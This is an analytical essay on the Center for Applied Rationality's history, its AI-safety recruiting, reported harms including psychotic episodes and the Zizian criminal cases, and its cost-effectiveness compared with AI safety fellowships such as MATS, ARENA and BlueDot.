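Salamon was in charge for much of this period and has little reason to exaggerate her own mistakes, so her account deserves some weight. But it is self-reported, and nobody measured the effects she describes. She calls *Comment reply* "personal guesswork" and wrote it without consulting most of the people who had worked on the programmes. People who have changed their minds about a project also tend to remember it as worse than it was.

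She may blame the focus on AI too much. She says CFAR also kept classes because the staff found them convincing or because students liked them, and an organisation with no interest in AI could easily do the same. She had once hoped that participants' personal goals would provide the missing feedback. But most people wanted things like a better career, better relationships or more skill at public speaking. She came to think that they could usually feel they were making progress on these by influencing other people, or themselves, without understanding the world any better. A cause-neutral CFAR would therefore also have needed to choose its tests carefully. Mathematics, programming and woodwork would be suitable, because mistakes in them are hard to explain away.

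Yudkowsky had proposed a safeguard against this years before. He wanted every teacher of rationality to have a serious job or hobby in some other field, and to be good enough at it that people respected them at least as much for that as for their teaching. Most of CFAR's instructors were full-time, so few could have met this standard.

Other people who knew CFAR well were more positive. One reader of *Comment reply*, who had seen the European workshops, thought that CFAR had got quite far and worried that people would summarise the post as "how CFAR failed". The reader put some of the blame on Berkeley, where money and influence go to persuasive people. Another reader, who said that CFAR's workshops had permanently increased their sense of agency, stressed how ambitious the project was. There may not have been many suitable people to find, and the training might take ten years to show results.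 That is possible, but nobody can improve the training if they have to wait ten years to find out whether it works.

Leah, a former instructor who had worked at CFAR for a year, wrote in the comments on *What's going on at CFAR?* that some colleagues were there because of AI risk. Leah had a different reason, so AI risk had much less influence on how Leah saw the curriculum and the participants. Leah used to describe the job as teaching defensive driving for the brain. So the pressure to recruit didn't affect all the teaching equally, and having more instructors who weren't there because of AI risk might have reduced it.

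### CFAR without the recruiting

The new CFAR doesn't aim to recruit people for AI safety work, to persuade anyone to support better AI policies, or to make the general public more rational. Salamon, its executive director, says that her own motives "do and don't relate to AI safety", and has promised to explain them in a separate post. She no longer asks staff or guests to make sacrifices because this will somehow help with AI risk. She invites people to come if they are interested and to continue as long as they can see that it is doing them good.

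CFAR now employs all its instructors and curriculum developers very part-time and pays them by the hour. In 2012–2020 many staff worked more than 60 hours a week, and Salamon thinks that fewer hours are healthier. Staff who have other work and other sources of meaning can also discuss more calmly whether CFAR should change direction or close. Part-time work also happens to bring CFAR closer to Yudkowsky's rule, although staff who have other jobs aren't necessarily good at them.

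Salamon's main principle is "no large costs without a feedback loop". CFAR shouldn't come to depend on staff, guests or donors giving up a lot for a distant benefit that they can't check. They should each have their own reasons to think that their involvement will help with something they care about, and be able to see whether it does. An experiment may occasionally go badly for someone, provided that CFAR learns from it. Salamon compares this to chess. You learn much more from losing with moves that seemed good to you than with moves a friend recommended, because your opponent's replies show you where your own thinking was wrong.

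She also worries that people who get used to following a teacher's odd instructions because of vague claims about AI might later follow someone more dangerous. Instructors therefore try to offer exercises as experiments that guests can judge for themselves. A reader wondered how well this fits with a workshop, since anyone with particular techniques to teach is giving some direction, and a format that suggests everyone is exploring together may confuse guests. The reader suggested telling guests which parts are instruction and which are shared exploration.

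The principle should protect people from being used, but it won't necessarily improve the teaching. Salamon's evidence for the change is that instructors at the November 2025 workshop felt relaxed and enjoyed reading the exit surveys, and that guests rated Questing above every other activity. One instructor, Jack Carroll, said he had liked the participants for the first time instead of feeling "at war" (he later called this an exaggeration). This is encouraging, but it is self-reported, and CFAR has been misled before by signals such as "students liked it". Guests can tell within a few months whether they're happier or getting more done, but it's much harder for them to tell whether their beliefs have become more accurate.

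Former colleagues were divided about the restart. Duncan Sabien, once CFAR's curriculum director, spoke strongly against CFAR in public, while two former instructors, Renshin and Adam Scholl, welcomed the restart. Salamon says a sizeable majority of the people she heard from were enthusiastic, though several old friends and colleagues quietly doubted it was a good idea.

### Can it pay for itself?

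When Salamon appealed for money at the end of 2025, CFAR had about $129,000, enough for around four months. The table shows the shortfall it expected on each of its activities in 2026.

| Activity | Expected net cost in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Administration | $72,000 |
| Venue in Bodega Bay, after income from other groups | $85,000 |
| Four workshops, after fees | $130,600 |
| Developing new classes | $25,000 |
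| Total | $312,600 |

CFAR put the cost of the venue lower, at $20,000 to $50,000, because using it for its own programmes saves renting somewhere else. With $129,000 in hand, CFAR would have been about $184,000 short by the end of the year, which explains why it hoped to raise $200,000, above its basic target of $125,000.

The workshops were the largest item. The one in November 2025 lost about $28,400, or more than $1,100 a guest if it had the usual 25. Salamon expects a workshop with 25 guests to make a profit if they all pay the full price, but many need financial aid. In the long run, she would like guests to cover more of the cost, because their willingness to pay would show whether the programme was any good.

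CFAR reported on the fundraising site Manifund in 2026 that the appeal had fallen short. It did not give the amount, but said it had spent all the money on staff who were preparing new workshops. It listed only two workshops for 2026, in January and September, instead of about four.

CFAR is still open and has continued to plan new workshops. If the new approach can't pay for itself, Salamon plans to close CFAR rather than return to the old approach, although CFAR would first look for other income. It could also sell the venue, which would cover its running costs for a few years.

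CFAR isn't entirely independent of AI-risk donors either. In the spring of 2025 it received $150,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes largely from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. A private donor gave another $166,000 that summer. Together the gifts would cover almost exactly one year of the losses in the table, so CFAR still depends heavily on a few large donors, whatever their reasons for giving.

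### Which objections were right?

The lawyer's prediction that a cause would distort the methods has held up best. CFAR promoted the technique of internal double crux because it led people to one conclusion, which is almost exactly what the lawyer had in mind. *What just happened?*, a later essay about the same community, argues more broadly that the future could go in so many ways that people with a strong drive to have an impact can nearly always find a story in which their work helps.

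But the lawyer expected the damage to come from dropping neutrality, and the problems Salamon describes began in 2012, four years before CFAR dropped it, and lasted until 2020. While CFAR was still officially neutral, its staff were already judging guests by their usefulness to AI safety. The 2016 announcement mostly described a commitment that already existed, so going back to calling itself neutral wouldn't have helped. Salamon was right that CFAR should be open about its aims, but CFAR was wrong to think that openness and good intentions would be enough to protect the teaching.

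The complaint about feedback was about half right. CFAR learned very little about whether its classes reduced the risk from AI, but Salamon says that its programmes for MIRI's researchers were sometimes fruitful. One technique, called Focusing, involves paying attention to a vague sense that something is off until you can say what it is. CFAR came to value a version for researchers partly because it had contributed to concrete progress in research. If a class helps someone solve a technical problem, that is real evidence that the class works, even if nobody knows whether the solution will make AI safer.

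It's harder to say whether sceptics stayed away, because CFAR doesn't seem to have counted them. The later record suggests that people with other interests did come, but that staff paid them less attention. The disappointing appeal fits Salamon's guess that there wasn't enough money for a second organisation. It's weak evidence, though, since a group that had been mostly inactive for five years may have lost donors who would have supported a neutral organisation in 2016.

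An organisation could commit itself openly to AI safety and still avoid CFAR's main mistake if it did not count agreement as success. A year after an exercise on AI risk, it could ask all the participants, including those who had become less worried, whether they still thought they had reasoned well and what had happened to their work. Bob's second burnout would then have counted against the technique, and so would similar cases that Salamon never heard about. An exercise that helps people think about AI should sometimes lead a committed researcher to change plans or leave the field, and the organisation would have to be willing to count that as a success.

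## Can this kind of training and community building do harm?

Rationality training has probably harmed a small number of participants, and the community around it may have sped up the development of advanced AI. A few groups on the edges of that community went badly wrong, and prosecutors have charged several members of one group with murder. Nobody has measured how common these harms are. The evidence is mostly personal accounts, one rough count and some unfinished court cases.

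### Did the warnings speed up AI?

Telling ambitious engineers that AI could become the most powerful technology in history may persuade some of them to build it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up general AI. Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in the subject, helped DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone took general AI seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed saying this about one of OpenAI's fiercest critics, but as a co-founder he should know why the company started.

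Some of the community's money also went to AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute who attended a CFAR workshop in 2013, was an early investor in DeepMind and led a large investment in Anthropic in 2021. In 2017, CFAR counted jobs at OpenAI and DeepMind among its successes.

In a comment on *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, one former participant wrote that a CFAR workshop had finally got them to study how to contribute to AI capabilities, meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful. They now think this was bad and aren't sure they have made up for it. They also suspect that most ways of making people more effective end up helping the AI researchers who worry least about disaster.

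That would be a serious problem for CFAR, but the benefit to safety may outweigh the harm. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people work on making AI more capable and 500 on making it safe. One more capabilities researcher adds 0.01% to the first group, which would bring a year's progress forward by less than an hour if progress depended only on the number of people. One more safety researcher adds 0.2% to the second. On these figures, a workshop that sent equal numbers of people into each group would still help safety more than it sped up capabilities.

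The calculation doesn't hold for someone who founds or funds a company, because that person can bring in thousands of others. So the claim that the community sped up AI depends mostly on a few people, and essays, conferences and personal introductions seem to have influenced them more than classes did. It also depends on what would have happened otherwise. The Google researchers who designed the transformer wanted better translation, and would have thought AI mattered without Yudkowsky. The community may have brought today's systems forward by months or even years, but other people would very likely have built them eventually.

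People who defend taking jobs at AI companies say that the companies will build powerful systems anyway, and that it's better if some of the staff are worried about the risks. Those staff can find dangerous behaviour before a release, and they have access to models that outsiders never see. In summer 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for signs of misalignment and published what they found. The companies probably wouldn't have done this if neither employed anyone who cared about misalignment.

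But safety work can also make a product more attractive. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them concerned about safety, published a method in which people compare a system's outputs and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. This made language models better at doing what people asked and helped turn them into ChatGPT. Staff who worry about safety don't necessarily get their way, either. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products.

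A safety researcher at an AI company probably lowers the risk if they can delay a release or change how the company trains its models. If their main effect is to reassure customers and regulators, they may raise it. When an impact report counts the job as a success without evidence of which effect it has, readers can't tell whether the job lowered or raised the risk.

### Mania and psychosis

CFAR tells people with a history of mania or psychosis that they should probably not come to a workshop, or should at least talk to a psychiatrist first. Mania is a state of extreme energy and overconfidence, and psychosis is a loss of the ability to tell what is real. The announcement of the new workshops said there was some evidence that meditation retreats, philosophy books and CFAR workshops could trigger these states in people prone to them. It also asked guests not to bring cannabis.

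Salamon said in the discussion that about 1,800 people had attended CFAR events of four and a half days or longer. She knew of two full-blown episodes at a workshop or shortly afterwards. One involved an early participant who'd had a milder episode a couple of years before, after reading the Sequences. The other happened in about 2018, to someone who may have had a milder episode under stress. During an exercise in trying things outside their comfort zone, this person took cannabis they had got from another guest.

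Salamon compared these guests with people who had committed to a workshop but hadn't yet attended. She knew of one episode in that group, and that person cancelled because of it. The comparison is sensible, but she didn't say how many people were in the group or how long they had waited.

Whether two psychotic episodes is a lot depends on how prone the guests were to them. If one guest in a thousand would have an episode in an ordinary year, 1,800 guests would be expected to have about 0.14 episodes in the four weeks from the start of a workshop (1,800 × 0.001 × 4/52), and two would be too many to put down to chance. If the guests were ten times as vulnerable, the expected number would be 1.4, and two would be unremarkable. A higher rate is plausible, because Salamon says that autistic people are common among rationalists and that people tell her autistic people have psychotic episodes more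 often. But she could count only the cases she heard about, so there may have been more than two.

A reader found the subject alarming and thought rationalists were strangely incurious about it. The reader argued that rationality is largely about working out what is real, so a good workshop should make psychosis less likely. The reader also thought the main benefit of the workshops was meeting people, which can be arranged without causing psychosis. Salamon replied that she had spent perhaps 200 hours over fifteen years trying to understand the problem. She guesses that episodes often happen when a mind tries to reorganise itself because of drugs, a sudden life change or intense self-examination.

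Another commenter compared the techniques to Linux, an operating system that lets experts do more with their computers but can leave a beginner with a machine that doesn't work. If that's right, CFAR should make sure people have the basics before teaching them to change how they think. CFAR's present advice might have kept both of the affected guests away, since each had already shown some sign of trouble, but it can't protect people who don't yet know they are vulnerable.

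### Jessica Taylor's account

Salamon's count doesn't cover people who became ill later, after joining the community. Jessica Taylor, who had used a CFAR workshop in 2015 to think about careers and then joined MIRI, had a psychotic break in 2017 and went to hospital. In October 2021 she wrote on LessWrong that she connected the break with the atmosphere around MIRI and CFAR. She described secrecy about research, fear that AI would soon kill everyone, and the sense that very few people could prevent it. She thought that much of what people had criticised at Leverage Research, a secretive organisation with ties to the rationalists, had happened around MIRI and CFAR too.

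Hundreds of comments followed. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied that Taylor had said too little about the influence of another circle of friends, and Taylor disputed that explanation. Some people who had worked at the same organisations remembered them quite differently. These accounts can't establish why one person became ill, and a stressful job is rarely the only cause of psychosis.

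Readers also argued about how relevant the account was to CFAR, since Taylor's job was at MIRI. The organisations were legally separate, but Salamon accepted that around 2018–2020 CFAR had been about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI. Taylor also estimated that she might never have joined MIRI without CFAR. If CFAR can claim some credit for recruiting her, it should also care about what the job was like.

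Salamon writes in *What's going on at CFAR?* that many of CFAR's own instructors also had "very hard times" between 2013 and 2020, which reminded some of them of the troubles of travelling bands. The surveys of participants wouldn't have picked this up.

### Sabien's warning

Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR for three years until 2019, thinks the problem is some of the people who run the workshops. When CFAR announced in 2025 that the workshops would return, he commented that he would strongly discourage his friends and family from going, because he didn't trust some of the staff to look after people in a vulnerable state. He had emailed at least one of them in June 2022 to say that they should leave any such project to others, and got no reply.

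Sabien called participants vulnerable because they spend several days away from home, questioning their goals and habits, among instructors with higher status than theirs. He wrote that he had seen staff put their own agendas, often unstated and not always about AI, ahead of what was best for a participant. He thought this hadn't been a problem for at least 95% of participants. If it was a problem for the other 5%, that would be about 90 of 1,800 people.

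Salamon disagreed. She said she had felt a duty of care to guests throughout, and that when she had an agenda relevant to a particular person, such as recruiting them for AI safety, she generally told them. The mistakes she had been trying to correct, she said, concerned how groups form their beliefs, not basic honesty or kindness towards individuals. A reader pointed out that people who disclose a conflict of interest usually aren't any less biased, and Salamon granted that this might be so.

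She also thinks a workshop is riskier than a weekend of tennis, and suspects that a number of guests suffered subtle damage to their skills, outlook or tastes that neither they nor CFAR could easily track. She admits that she has harmed people herself by trying to talk to parts of their minds that couldn't cope with outside pressure. They tended to be people desperate to be useful to AI safety rather than ordinary workshop guests, and some felt that their lives wouldn't matter if they lost a job at CFAR or MIRI.

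Someone who had worked on the AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops said it sometimes felt callous to spend days supporting a participant through personal problems and then decide fairly quickly, in a meeting, that they weren't good enough. The workshops were openly part of MIRI's hiring process, but about a quarter of the time went on Circling, an intimate kind of group conversation about what people are feeling in the moment. The former staff member knew of no case in which anyone had exploited or mistreated a participant, and thought that those who had a bad experience mostly felt they had wasted their time.

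Sabien wouldn't give details, saying he was being as specific as he could. Another commenter thought this was unfair to CFAR, because nobody can answer an accusation without knowing what it is, and people might gossip about it for years. Sabien may well have had good reasons, such as protecting someone's privacy, but outsiders have only one well-placed former employee's word against another's. One commenter said Sabien had also been very unhappy with how CFAR treated him, which could have left him with a grudge or helped him see the organisation more clearly.

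Readers' votes on the warning were almost evenly split. Sabien argued that this is what you'd expect if a process consistently harmed a few people and left most unharmed. He's right, but you might see the same split if the warning were mistaken and many readers trusted him.

### Practising on someone else's authority

Unlike students in most classes, a student of rationality may get no warning that a teacher is bad. If you follow a cookery teacher's instructions and the food is horrible, you stop trusting the teacher. But suppose a rationality instructor teaches an odd way of questioning your feelings, and says that it will eventually make you better at preventing a disaster decades away. You can't check the result, so you have to rely on the instructor's judgment. If you feel worse, you might take that as a sign that the exercise is working, and each strange instruction you accept makes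 the next one seem more normal.

High stakes make this worse. Even a one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people is worth 8,000 lives on average, so someone who reasons only by expected value can be talked into almost any sacrifice. The sacrifice need not be for AI safety. *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an article in the magazine *Asterisk* by the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan, draws on interviews with ten people connected with various groups near the community. It describes how the leader of one group, Black Lotus, convinced some followers that he would achieve fantastic things once he stopped being depressed, and that they should therefore devote themselves to curing him, no matter what they had to give up.

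Brennan thinks distrust of authority can make people more vulnerable to this, because someone who has given up on ordinary experts, and doubts that they can do better alone, may go looking for a person who is "even more right". Taylor told Brennan that rationalists "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

Leverage Research shows how a group can go wrong without any one person being the villain. Its researchers developed a theory of how beliefs and goals fit together, and a practice called "belief reporting", in which people resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. Someone who was only annoyed with their partner that day might report not loving them, and then break up with them. Researchers began to use the word "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that pass from one person to another, and over time many came to believe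 the occult had real power. Eventually, factions used rituals to fight each other. Brennan's interviewees said that in the worst parts of Leverage, everyone was both a victim and a perpetrator.

Other groups at Leverage stayed fairly normal, and these tended to have a goal in the outside world, such as launching a cryptocurrency. Brennan found the same thing elsewhere. People in the healthy groups remembered learning to drive, getting a programming job or scrambling thirty eggs in a wok, while people in the unhealthy ones remembered ten-hour conversations about each other's psychology. Members of the unhealthy groups also tended to live, work and socialise with the same few people, so nobody was around to tell them something was odd.

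CFAR looks like an exception, since it has always worked on psychology. Brennan explains that it mostly tested new techniques on outside volunteers, for about an hour each, and kept the ones that seemed to leave participants happier and better off. Testing briefly on outsiders is a real safeguard, but choosing techniques by their apparent benefits is a weaker one, because an exercise can leave someone happier at the end of a workshop and worse off a few months later. The workshops' short length probably protects people too, since most guests go home after five days to friends who don't know CFAR's techniques.

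### The Zizians

The most notorious of these groups is known as the Zizians, after Jack "Ziz" LaSota, whom the authorities describe as its leader. LaSota's lawyers say she rejects the name and denies that she and her friends are a cult. WTOP News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026) describes its members as young, highly intelligent computer scientists who seem to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI. Investigators have linked the group to six deaths since 2022, including those of two members.

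| Event | State of the case |
|---|---|
| Attack on a landlord in California in 2022, in which a member of the group died | Two people face murder and attempted murder charges, with a trial tentatively due in January 2027 |
| Killing of the same landlord in January 2025 | Prosecutors have charged another person with murder |
| Shooting of Rita and Richard Zajko in Pennsylvania on New Year's Eve 2022 | In June 2026 prosecutors charged their daughter Michelle with murder, which she had previously denied |
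| Shootout in Vermont in January 2025, in which the border agent David Maland and a member of the group, Felix Bauckholt, died | Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murdering Maland and could face the death penalty |
| Arrests in Maryland in February 2025 | LaSota has pleaded not guilty to a federal gun charge |

The outline of the cases comes from WTOP News and The Independent's *Members of Zizians group attend hearing ahead of Maryland trespassing trial*. The California date comes from *Zizian Death Cult Murder Trial Delayed Again* by Ngo, who is hostile to the group and has a book about it to sell.

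The Vermont case has moved slowly. In September the judge complained that prosecutors weren't sharing evidence with the defence efficiently enough, and set another hearing for 23 November (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*). Youngblut's lawyers also dispute how the shooting came about. They say border agents already knew Bauckholt's visa was valid when they decided to remove the pair from their car by force, according to NEPM's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026).

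Fenton (2026) reported on 12 November, in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, that LaSota will represent herself in Maryland. Moise (2026) reports, in *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare*, that prosecutors haven't charged her with any of the killings.

LaSota had attended CFAR events before turning against the organisation. In November 2019, police arrested her and three others during a protest outside a CFAR alumni gathering in Sonoma County, California. So the group was connected with CFAR, but the relationship was already hostile by the time anyone died.

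Brennan thinks the violence came from the Zizians' beliefs, especially an unusual version of decision theory. The theory starts from the reasonable idea that a blackmailer who can predict you will never pay has no reason to threaten you, so it can help to be someone who never gives in. According to Brennan, the group concluded that you should always escalate when threatened. This works only if the other side knows your policy and will back down because of it. A police officer at a traffic stop has probably never heard of the policy, and won't back down anyway. Brennan admits that any account of the group's inner life is speculative, because there are no former members to interview, and the courts haven't yet decided who did what.

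### What the training causes and whom it attracts

Few people who attend a CFAR workshop go on to join a violent group, so the training alone can't have caused what happened, though it may have contributed. Rationalists admire "taking ideas seriously" (acting on whatever follows from your beliefs) and "agency" (pursuing your goals even when that means doing something unusual). Brennan points out that both helped rationalists respond early to COVID-19, but that both are dangerous in someone whose beliefs are wrong.

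The community also attracts people who were already struggling. Brennan thinks the Sequences seem to promise that you can learn to solve all your problems and help decide the future of humanity. This appeals most to people with severe problems, and many members of the harmful groups were poor, mentally ill, traumatised or cut off from their families. Such people are easier to mistreat and have fewer places to go if they want to leave. Some would presumably have had a bad time in any close-knit group.

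But the kind of people who join can't be the whole explanation. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he moved into Benton House, an early rationalist group house, and he believed that the future depended on his getting out of bed to learn programming. He became less depressed and now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health. The same ideas and a similar vulnerability led to a good result in a house that helped people become independent.

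According to Brennan, the man charged with killing the California landlord seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. So if the charge is true, neither a workshop nor life in a closed group can explain the killing.

Rationalists may not be unusually prone to any of this. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected they are only "more interestingly dysfunctional", since a murder with a philosophical justification gets more attention than an ordinary one. To find out, someone would have to compare how common harmful groups are among rationalists and among similar people, such as young programmers who move to the Bay Area for other reasons. Brennan knows of perhaps half a dozen strange groups, some of them harmless, but that figure means little unless we know how many rationalists there are.

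### The people whom surveys miss

CFAR's research on its alumni could easily have missed serious harm. The 2015 study reported averages, and an average can rise while some people suffer. Happiness, for example, went up by 0.19 standard deviations. You would get the same result if 95% of participants gained 0.25 and the other 5% lost a full standard deviation (0.95 × 0.25 − 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.19). Anyone who had broken down or come to hate CFAR also had little reason to answer the second survey.

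The 2017 impact report was even less likely to find harm, because it counted only gains and the follow-up interviews were with the alumni who seemed most successful. This can mislead, because a case study that ends when someone takes a job leaves out whatever happens afterwards. In January 2017, for instance, CFAR described Taylor's move to MIRI as an example of its influence, and she became ill later that year.

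CFAR could have looked for harm directly by asking everyone it accepted, including those who then cancelled, about breakdowns, lost jobs and broken friendships over the following two years. An outside organisation would have had to collect the answers in confidence, since people may not want to tell CFAR's staff about harm those staff had caused them. Sabien might then have been able to give the details he couldn't post in public.

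## Would the same people and money do more good elsewhere?

A donor who wants only to reduce the risk from AI could probably do more good elsewhere. General rationality workshops made more sense in 2012, when the field had few other ways to find people. But workshops are cheap, and the people who run the main alternatives haven't shown how much difference those make either, so the gain from switching may be small.

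The comparison depends on what the next dollar or the next year of someone's work will achieve, not on whether past work was good. CFAR's part in the founding of the Future of Life Institute is evidence that its early work was valuable, but a donor in 2026 can't fund that again. The field has also grown. In 2008, one more full-time worker would have increased its size by a fifth. Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) estimates that between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships this year, so one more newcomer now adds much less.

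Even a programme that has mostly wasted its money could deserve funding for a particular workshop if the participants' decisions mattered a great deal.

### From 159 careers to a net gain

CFAR's staff counted 159 alumni whose careers had improved partly because of CFAR. If CFAR deserves 5% of the credit on average, that is equivalent to improving about 8 careers by itself, and if it deserves 50%, about 80. The two MIRI researchers who put numbers on CFAR's influence gave answers from 10% to about 50%, but CFAR had picked them as examples of its influence, so the average is probably lower.

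The next step is to subtract what the staff could have done directly. Suppose that CFAR used 50 staff-years to achieve this, that each career credited to it adds five years of useful AI safety work, and that the staff would have been as useful in the field as the alumni were. (All three numbers are invented, to show how the calculation works.)

| CFAR's share of the credit | Equivalent careers | Years of work gained | Net of 50 staff-years |
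|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 40 | −10 |
| 20% | 32 | 160 | +110 |
| 50% | 80 | 400 | +350 |

On these assumptions CFAR breaks even if it deserves about 6% of the credit, since 50 ÷ (159 × 5) = 0.063. But the table counts all 159 careers as AI safety careers, and only 62 of them were at MIRI, at effective altruist and AI organisations, or in preparation for technical AI safety work. If the rest don't count, the break-even share rises to 16%. However, the staff may be better at teaching than at research. If they would have been only half as useful as the alumni, the share falls back to 8%.

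Salaries understate what staff time is worth. In 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), leaders of 17 organisations, including CFAR and MIRI, estimated how much money would make up for losing a recent hire for three years. The medians were $250,000 for a junior hire and $1 million for a senior one, or about $83,000 and $333,000 a year. At those rates, 50 staff-years would be worth $4.2 million to $16.7 million, compared with the $2.4 million Open Philanthropy gave CFAR for general support. These figures are very rough, because the leaders answered quickly and disagreed widely, with some valuing a senior hire at more than $10 million.

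The same survey gives some support to CFAR. The leaders also chose the skills they most needed, and the top answer was good calibration, wide knowledge and the ability to work out what's important. It scored 41, against 23 for technical expertise in AI. That fits Salamon's claim that good reasoning was the bottleneck, although two of the 38 people surveyed worked at CFAR. The result shows that employers wanted people with good judgment, but not that a workshop could produce them.

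### Teaching AI safety instead

The obvious alternative is to recruit people by teaching them AI safety. MATS, the largest of the research fellowships, pairs each fellow with an experienced researcher for about twelve weeks. ARENA runs a five-week course in London on the machine-learning skills that AI safety research needs. BlueDot Impact mostly runs online courses of 25 to 40 hours. The table gives the organisations' self-reported figures.

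| Programme | Intake | Money | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | About 120 offers to 2,200 applicants, summer 2026 | $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing per fellow, plus housing, meals and travel | About 80% of alumni from before 2025 work in AI safety |
| ARENA | 26 finishers from 571 applicants, May–June 2026 | No figure in its impact report | 6 had jobs in the field, and 6 more were in hiring processes |
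| BlueDot Impact | Over 10,000 people trained | $71 million raised | 25% in "impactful roles" within six months |

The MATS figures come from MATS (2026), a MATS recruitment notice and Ryan Kidd, who was raising money for MATS. The BlueDot figures come from BlueDot's own account of its history and from its course page. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* points out that BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role or explain how it arrived at 25%.

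Someone who beats nearly twenty other applicants to a place on an AI safety fellowship was probably heading for AI safety already, so MATS's 80% is much less surprising than the same figure would be for a CFAR workshop. In a MATS survey quoted in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. Kidd replied in the discussion that the main aim is to get talented people into the field as fast as possible, rather than to find people who would never have entered it. By that standard, the self-reported results are decent but modest. Of the alumni, 10% said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months.

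A count of participants' jobs can be a misleading measure of a course's effect. ARENA (2026) says that all six participants with confirmed jobs had them before the course began. It also reports six hiring processes, two of which came about because of the course. ARENA calls these two "counterfactual placements", though neither person had a job yet. For the previous course, ARENA credits itself with one hiring process among 29 participants.

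The courses may help in ways that counting jobs doesn't measure. ARENA's latest participants guessed that learning the same material alone would have taken 9.6 weeks instead of five. If they're right, the course saved the 26 of them about 120 weeks, or a little over two years, before subtracting the teachers' time. One participant said they hadn't learned the material much faster, and that the main benefit was the structure and motivation to learn it at all. CFAR's instructors give much the same reason for running retreats.

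BlueDot made a more careful estimate for its 2022 course on AI alignment. Of the people who took the course, 18 were working on AI safety at the start and 123 were doing so roughly full-time by 2024. BlueDot attributed only 20 of the extra 105 to the course, meaning they wouldn't otherwise have been in the field, based on their survey answers and the career plans they had described in 2022. That is about one in five of the newcomers, and 6% of everyone who took the course. The 6% is far higher than the 1% that would make a CFAR workshop look cheap, though people who sign up for a course on AI alignment are already interested in it.

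### Would someone else have got the job?

Even if a course turns someone into an AI safety researcher, the field may not gain a researcher. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* says there is a gain only if the person would not have become a researcher anyway and nobody equally good would otherwise have filled the job. If a laboratory has one vacancy and ten suitable applicants, a programme that produces an eleventh mainly changes who gets hired.

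None of the 17 programmes in that review has published anything on the second test. The closest evidence comes from 80,000 Hours, which found candidates for employers and reported 15 cases in which the employer hired someone it hadn't otherwise been considering. This doesn't show whether the next-best candidate would have been nearly as good.

Founders are a partial exception, because they create jobs instead of filling them. About 10% of MATS's older alumni have founded an AI safety organisation or team. One of these is Apollo Research, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs it, says it wouldn't exist without MATS. His claim is self-reported, like Tegmark's praise of CFAR, but if the same is true of even a few founders, that could matter more than all the ordinary placements. MATS has since added a track for people who want to found organisations or build the field (MATS, 2026).

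The first test would be fairly easy. Every programme scores its applicants, so it could compare those who just got in with those who just missed, and check online whether they were working in AI safety eighteen months later. The two groups should be very similar, since early ratings can miss the strongest people. When a senior researcher looked back at 60 junior ones, the two strongest performers had initially been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

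Someone who selects participants for another programme objected that comparing past applicants would miss most of the value. They run their course mainly for the best three people out of fifteen, and nobody comparable to those three gets rejected. It's a good objection, but it implies that the programme may do little for the other twelve. Kidd objected to a proposal to admit people at random, arguing that the field has only a few years left and should give places only to the strongest applicants. That objection doesn't apply to comparing past applicants, because MATS has already accepted or rejected them.

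### What a career costs

A MATS fellow costs at least $27,000 in stipend and computing. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists about $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025, when MATS was taking about 200 fellows a year. That is about $104,000 per fellow, though some of the money was probably for later years, so the cost may be lower.

CFAR expected its 2026 activities, including four workshops, to cost $312,600 more than they brought in. If each workshop had 25 guests, that shortfall is about $3,100 a guest. With the money needed for one MATS fellow at the higher estimate, a donor could cover the shortfall for about 33 CFAR guests.

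If one in a hundred CFAR guests moved into AI safety because of a workshop, each new AI safety career would cost CFAR's donors about $313,000. For MATS, suppose that 80% of fellows go on to work in AI safety and that a fifth of those wouldn't have done so otherwise, which is about the share BlueDot found. Then 16% of fellows have a new career because of MATS, and each new career costs $650,000. If half wouldn't have done so otherwise, each costs $260,000. Whether CFAR costs more or less than MATS per new career therefore depends on how many CFAR guests change career because of a workshop and how many MATS fellows would have worked in AI safety anyway, and nobody has measured either.

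Two things still favour MATS. Its fellows have already done some research by the time they finish, whereas a software engineer who decides at a CFAR workshop to work on AI safety may well need a place at MATS next. CFAR has also stopped trying to recruit, so one in a hundred is now probably too high. However, the comparison leaves out the time of MATS's volunteer mentors, and the field is shorter of mentors than of anything else.

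### What the field is short of

In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders, who described plenty of talented junior people but too few senior people to supervise them. An organisation that can't spare anyone to train a newcomer hires only people who can already work alone, even if it has money to hire more. Żurek also finds shortages of research managers, experienced operations staff and people who can decide which projects to fund. Only a few dozen people in the world make those funding decisions for AI safety.

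This counts against a recruitment programme whose median guest is 25, but is more favourable to the idea of improving the people already in the field. Teichman's interviewees especially wanted research taste, the ability to pick promising questions, keep a project to a sensible size and drop what isn't working. CFAR's classes aim at something similar, but people seem to acquire research taste by working with someone who has it, so an instructor who can't do the research is poorly placed to teach it.

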